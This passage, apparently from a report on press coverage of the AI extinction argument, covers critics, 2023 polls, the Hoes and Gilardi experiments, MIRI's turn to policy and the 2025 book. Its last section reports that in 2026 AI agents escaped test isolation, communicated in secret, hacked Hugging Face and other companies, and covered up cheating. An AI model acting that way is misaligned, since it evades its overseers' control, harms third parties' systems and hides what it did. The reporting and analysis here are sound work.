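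### Too much credit, or too little respect?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who are credited on the "stochastic parrots" paper, replied to the pause letter on 31 March. They were dismayed by how favourably the media had treated it. They thought its talk of powerful digital minds was fantasy and distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. Semafor noted at the end of its guide that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton also thought the letter distracted from real problems.

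New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* later argued that both the alarm and the advertising exaggerate how powerful AI is. A Prospect columnist thought readers could reject both the doomers and the people who want to speed AI up and still think about the long term, starting with biased systems that help decide criminal cases and welfare claims. The Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, since several signatories were selling AI.

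That suspicion doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who had no product. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* replied that the panic was his product, and named him and Tristan Harris, the co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as people who had made a business of it. MIRI does depend on donations from people who share its fears, but so does almost any campaign, and that doesn't make the fears unfounded. His pessimism was also a poor way to raise money, since he had told potential donors that nothing they paid for was likely to work.

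In a *Minds and Machines* study, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund examined 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. After the release, coverage of AI rose tenfold, relied more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. This supports part of Gebru's complaint. However, the study covers how journalists portrayed AI in general, and doesn't show how many articles gave the extinction argument in a form that Yudkowsky or Bostrom would recognise. In October 2023, Griffin wrote in *How fear could stop us* that the summer's headlines had made AI seem totally powerful and totally evil.

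Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, writing in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, described AI safety as a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in companies, universities and government. The paper is a more careful version of what Matsakis wrote for Semafor, and it gives reporters a reason for caution. Three worried experts from different institutions may have formed their opinions on the same forum, so a story that quotes all three may have less independent support than it seems to. This shared background isn't evidence that the experts are wrong.

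Forum members complained that journalists wrote about the sort of people who believed the argument instead of the argument itself. The way journalists described Yudkowsky partly supports this complaint. The Spectator called him a "combative autodidact" and a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don't Wear Fedoras* called him the "fedora-wearing AI researcher", although its writer admitted to being on an Eliezer Yudkowsky kick and meant the piece as a primer. David Wallace-Wells, a New York Times opinion writer, asked why people build something they think may destroy humanity and, according to Semafor, concluded that catastrophic thinking had spread through much of society. That may be true, but a general mood can't explain why these particular people settled on this danger.

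Newspapers also kept sorting Yudkowsky into a camp. His publisher's author page lists the New York Times's "Who's Who" of the AI movement and a Washington Post guide to "AI's Rival Factions". Like Semafor's guide, these articles tell readers which camp a person belongs to, and a camp is easier to describe in a paragraph than an argument.

In August 2025, after Cade Metz had described the movement in the Times as a kind of technological religion, a correspondent from the community sent him an objection. The correspondent pointed out that Ray Kurzweil had preached a much more religious-sounding future of immortality and merging with machines, yet hadn't attracted the same following. The correspondent didn't think Yudkowsky had more charisma than Kurzweil, and argued that engineers had listened to Yudkowsky because his reasoning looked sound to people who were used to science and technology.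 On this view, a reporter who wanted to explain his influence would have had to explain his reasoning.

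## Did the coverage change public opinion, policy or later reporting?

In April 2023 nearly half of Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI might end the human race. Nobody can say how many were worried because of Yudkowsky, since other events that spring could also have worried them. The easiest effect to document is on MIRI, his own organisation, which listed the reception of the TIME article among its reasons for putting politics ahead of research.

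### The polls of spring 2023

On 3 April, five days after the article appeared, the polling company YouGov put three questions to 20,810 American adults. The first was about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, YouGov (2023) told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked if they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the third, 19% said they were very concerned, and 27% somewhat concerned, that AI would cause the end of the human race.

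Critics on social media and in the press complained that the earlier questions had put people in a gloomy mood, so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later. This one asked about extinction in general first, let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it, and asked about the pause afterwards. One person in ten said it was impossible, but 46% were again concerned, so the order of the questions doesn't seem to explain the first result.

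| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause, after a sentence about the letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov | 3 April | Same people | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 US adult citizens | Six-month pause, in three wordings | 57–61% support, 19–22% oppose |
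| YouGov | 7–11 April | Same people | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May | 4,415 US adults | AI "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind" | 61% agree, 22% disagree |

The second YouGov poll also gives reasons not to make too much of the 46%. AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it, even though AI is just one way it could end. YouGov attributes this to people being more willing to say they are worried when asked about a specific cause.

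Support for a pause varied little with the wording. It was 57% when YouGov gave no arguments, 61% when it described the letter and 60% when it added the critics' reply. About 330 people answered each version, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Rethink Priorities, a research group, tried to replicate YouGov's work with 2,444 adults on 14 April and found lower support. According to AI Impacts, 51% of Rethink Priorities' respondents supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed one after reading messages from both sides.

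Yudkowsky had asked for an indefinite halt, which someone who supported a six-month pause could easily oppose. The closest question in AI Impacts' comparison is about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. It came from a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which AI Impacts describes as an advocacy organisation in favour of caution.

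The claim attached to the Reuters/Ipsos figure got much stronger as journalists repeated it. Ipsos (2023) asked its AI questions in a survey mainly about the 2024 election and the debt ceiling. The statement it put to respondents included "could" and "may", and only 26% agreed strongly. The Reuters headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), dropped both words, although the story's first sentence restored "could". Business Insider then reported that 61% believed AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". Doocy had similarly cut the words that made Yudkowsky's sentence uncertain.

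### Why the polls can't isolate one article

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the pause letter and the TIME article both appeared on 29 March. YouGov began asking questions five days later. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was front-page news at the start of May, about a week before Ipsos started interviewing. Polls that ask people what they think, but not what they have read, can't show how much of their worry came from each event. If anything, the YouGov questions favour the letter over the TIME article as a cause, since one of them described the letter and none mentioned Yudkowsky.

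Ideally, a poll would have asked the same question before and after the article. The closest is a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, before the Bankless interview and the release of GPT-4. According to figures listed by AI Impacts, 55% of Americans were worried about an existential threat from AI and 44% were not. That is higher than YouGov's 46%, but the polls asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that worry fell. The Monmouth poll does show that many Americans would say they were worried before Yudkowsky reached a general audience.

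The one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May, after all these polls, so it can't have influenced them, but it probably influenced later ones. It called for making the risk a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the full sentence. The following year, about 40% of 273 students polled by the Harvard Undergraduate Association agreed with it.

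The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such dangers, has a better measure of what people think about unprompted. Since December 2022 it has asked samples of Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and it counts a person as aware if the list includes AI, robots or computers. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in the summer of 2026.

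The share rose from 7% to 12% over the four months in which ChatGPT took off, Bing's chatbot behaved erratically, OpenAI released GPT-4 and TIME published Yudkowsky's article. The Observatory attributes the rise to the publicity around ChatGPT. Over the following year, the share rose only three points, although the article was still available. It then rose ten points between December 2025 and the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The Observatory thinks this rise was faster than in the previous two years, and perhaps comparable to the one after ChatGPT's release.

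The headline of Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* claims more than the survey shows. A respondent may know the argument and still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid instead of AI. The post warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself. The trend is more informative than any one figure because the group has asked the question the same way each time.

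### What happened to people who read or heard the argument

The Observatory also ran the only direct test of the TIME article's effect on readers. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid survey participants, and gave each group of 50 a different news item about extinction. It asked participants about the danger before and after they read or watched the item.

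After reading Yudkowsky's article, 48% of its readers ranked AI higher among the likely causes of extinction. Readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 points, the largest change for any item, and their concern rose by 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The share who ranked AI higher was 52% for an Economist item and lowest, at around 30%, for two Fox News items. The Observatory thought that readers' trust in the outlet explained the pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation, because another TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised the average estimate by only about 4 points.

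With 50 readers, a result of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the test can't distinguish Yudkowsky's result from The Economist's and only just distinguishes it from Fox News's. There was also no control group, and readers answered the same question before and after an alarming article, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Nobody checked a month later whether the readers were still worried. Still, the test makes it hard to argue that the article put ordinary readers off, as some forum users had feared, at least in the first few minutes.

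Soares later tried something similar with a live audience. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he had written with Yudkowsky, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. They asked people to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

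The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by twenty points. The average rose by six points, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better.

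The speaker was also an author of the study, and people who attend a weekday evening talk about everyone dying are hardly a typical audience. Their estimate started at 50%, while 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives reasons to expect less receptive audiences elsewhere: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

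### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the pause letter had complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from what companies were already doing. A 2023 editorial in Nature made the same complaint, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its call for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Neither side had much evidence at the time.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Their three experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's were about present harms such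 as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, the same people should also have cared less about present harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.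 In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

So a few frightening headlines don't reliably make people less worried about biased software. But the critics were mostly worried about institutions, which the experiments didn't test. Even if readers and voters can worry about two things at once, editors have limited pages and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this distinction and says the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test months of coverage or an argument as long as Yudkowsky's.

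### MIRI puts politics first

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a strategy update that made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards superhuman AI until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't yet agree, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment they would need to stop a dangerous project later.

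Bourgon gave three reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of MIRI's staff expected, which made them think superhuman AI might need few further discoveries. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive than MIRI expected, and he cited the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME article. Finally, extinction had become a respectable subject, and he thought public statements by Hinton and Bengio were pivotal in that.

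The article's reception was therefore one of the reasons MIRI changed course, as MIRI has said more than once. It reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and told its newsletter subscribers that the article and the TED talk "appear to have had a big impact". Page views don't measure agreement, and MIRI was judging its own publicity. But to explain the change, it matters only that MIRI's leaders believed the publicity had worked. They had also nearly run out of alternatives. Bourgon admitted that he thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

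A dissenting note in the update argued that MIRI's real advantage was research, and that it would achieve more by giving government advisers and AI companies solid technical evidence than by making philosophical arguments to the public. One forum reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politicians but would discourage technical researchers. Another welcomed the change but had found the tone of the TIME article unprofessional, and hoped Yudkowsky would learn a calmer manner from his colleagues.

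Four months later MIRI (2024) set out its communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down", the phrase from the TIME headline. MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Yudkowsky had written in June 2022 that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, but within two years his organisation was devoting most of its public effort to persuading them not to build it.

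The coverage's effect on governments is harder to trace. Politicians were talking about extinction by late 2023. At one of the US Senate's forums on AI that year, Bourgon heard Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, open by asking everyone for their p(doom). *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. By then, though, officials had heard the warning from Hinton and the heads of AI companies. No government has adopted the moratorium Yudkowsky asked for.

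### The book

Newspapers continued to cover Yudkowsky in 2024 and made his claims sound more definite. In February he told Tom Lamont of the Guardian that, if forced to give a probability, he thought the remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", and that it could be two or ten. A year earlier, on Bankless, he had refused to give a date. The design magazine HOLO's note on the interview, *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024), presented this loose guess as a forecast in its title but quoted him accurately in the text.

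*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. The title includes the condition that Doocy and several newspapers had left out in 2023, so anyone who quotes it also mentions that somebody has to build the AI first. It is also blunter than Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which had qualified the claim by calling everyone's death the "most likely" result under anything like present circumstances.

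The book became a bestseller. In a LessWrong post for its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) listed admirers including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio (So8res is Soares's forum name). They also reported that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, had held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. They chose these examples themselves, and the reviews were more mixed.

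The most thorough criticism came from Clara Collier in Asterisk, a magazine whose readers know the subject well. She found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that are never fully explained. Her main objection was that the argument hadn't changed when the technology did. In 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about programs designed by hand, and he had little faith in neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing, but it reaches the same conclusion. Collier thought this training might count against the argument, because it gives the system human values and habits of thought from the start.

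A MIRI employee answered on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky's case had never depended on the kind of technology. The employee argued that any system powerful enough to end wars or invent new medicine is far easier to build without concern for people than with it, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody designs their inner workings. They also said that the book's online supplement discusses human writing at length. Another user objected that it is reasonable to say a powerful AI would be hard to make safe, but the book claims that everyone will die. An AI might win and then strike a bargain with people, or turn out to want nothing in particular. Ruling out such cases takes an argument about how real systems work, which was also Collier's point.

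*Book review* (Williams, 2026), posted in November on a blog that is usually about the environment, begins with the book's "hyperbolic" title. Williams hadn't planned to read the book, so the title may have put off some readers and attracted others.

### Reporting after the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had supposedly isolated for a test, found ways to communicate with each other and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies. Reporters now had an actual case of AI systems escaping their makers' control for the first time, so they no longer needed to use an illustration from LessWrong.

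The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, for example, draws on a 91-page investigation of the attack and on a Substack post by one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and feared that later swarms would hide their tracks better. Cotra had argued with Yudkowsky in the MIRI chat logs of 2021, so the magazine was quoting a participant in the original debate about evidence from her own investigation. None of the five articles compared earlier did this. The article wrongly attributes the hack to a swarm of some 1,200 agents, whereas METR, one of the groups that investigated, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

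Jesse Singal returns to the theory in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, published in The Dispatch. He introduces Yudkowsky as the godfather of the doomers, a man who "defected from the optimists' camp", and mentions the book. He defines superintelligence and p(doom), tells readers that the claim is very controversial, and explains that a machine needn't be malicious to kill people. He explains more than Semafor did in 2023, but his example is the paperclip maximiser, which The Week and AFP had used three years before. It leaves readers thinking that the problem is a badly worded order.

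Sceptical articles have changed less. VentureBeat's Carl Franzen traced the latest alarm to three people at Anthropic: Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned; Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10%; and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hubinger's figure specifies an outcome and a deadline, which the p(doom) figures of 2023 often did not. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) replied that he was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Hinton had already raised this concern about bad actors, and sharing it gives a reader no reason to reject Yudkowsky's.

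Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should show the steps that lead to it. This is a fair demand, which Yudkowsky's mail-order protein scenario only partly meets. The two writers have spent their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. They also doubt that AI is close to being conscious or acting on motives of its own, and see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted on any. Yet they acknowledge that those agents broke their instructions, communicated in secret and covered up their cheating. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that the danger comes from systems that are very good at reaching an outcome, whether or not they are conscious. The agents were far less capable than the AI he had in mind, but their behaviour is closer to his description than to the killer robots of Semafor's guide.
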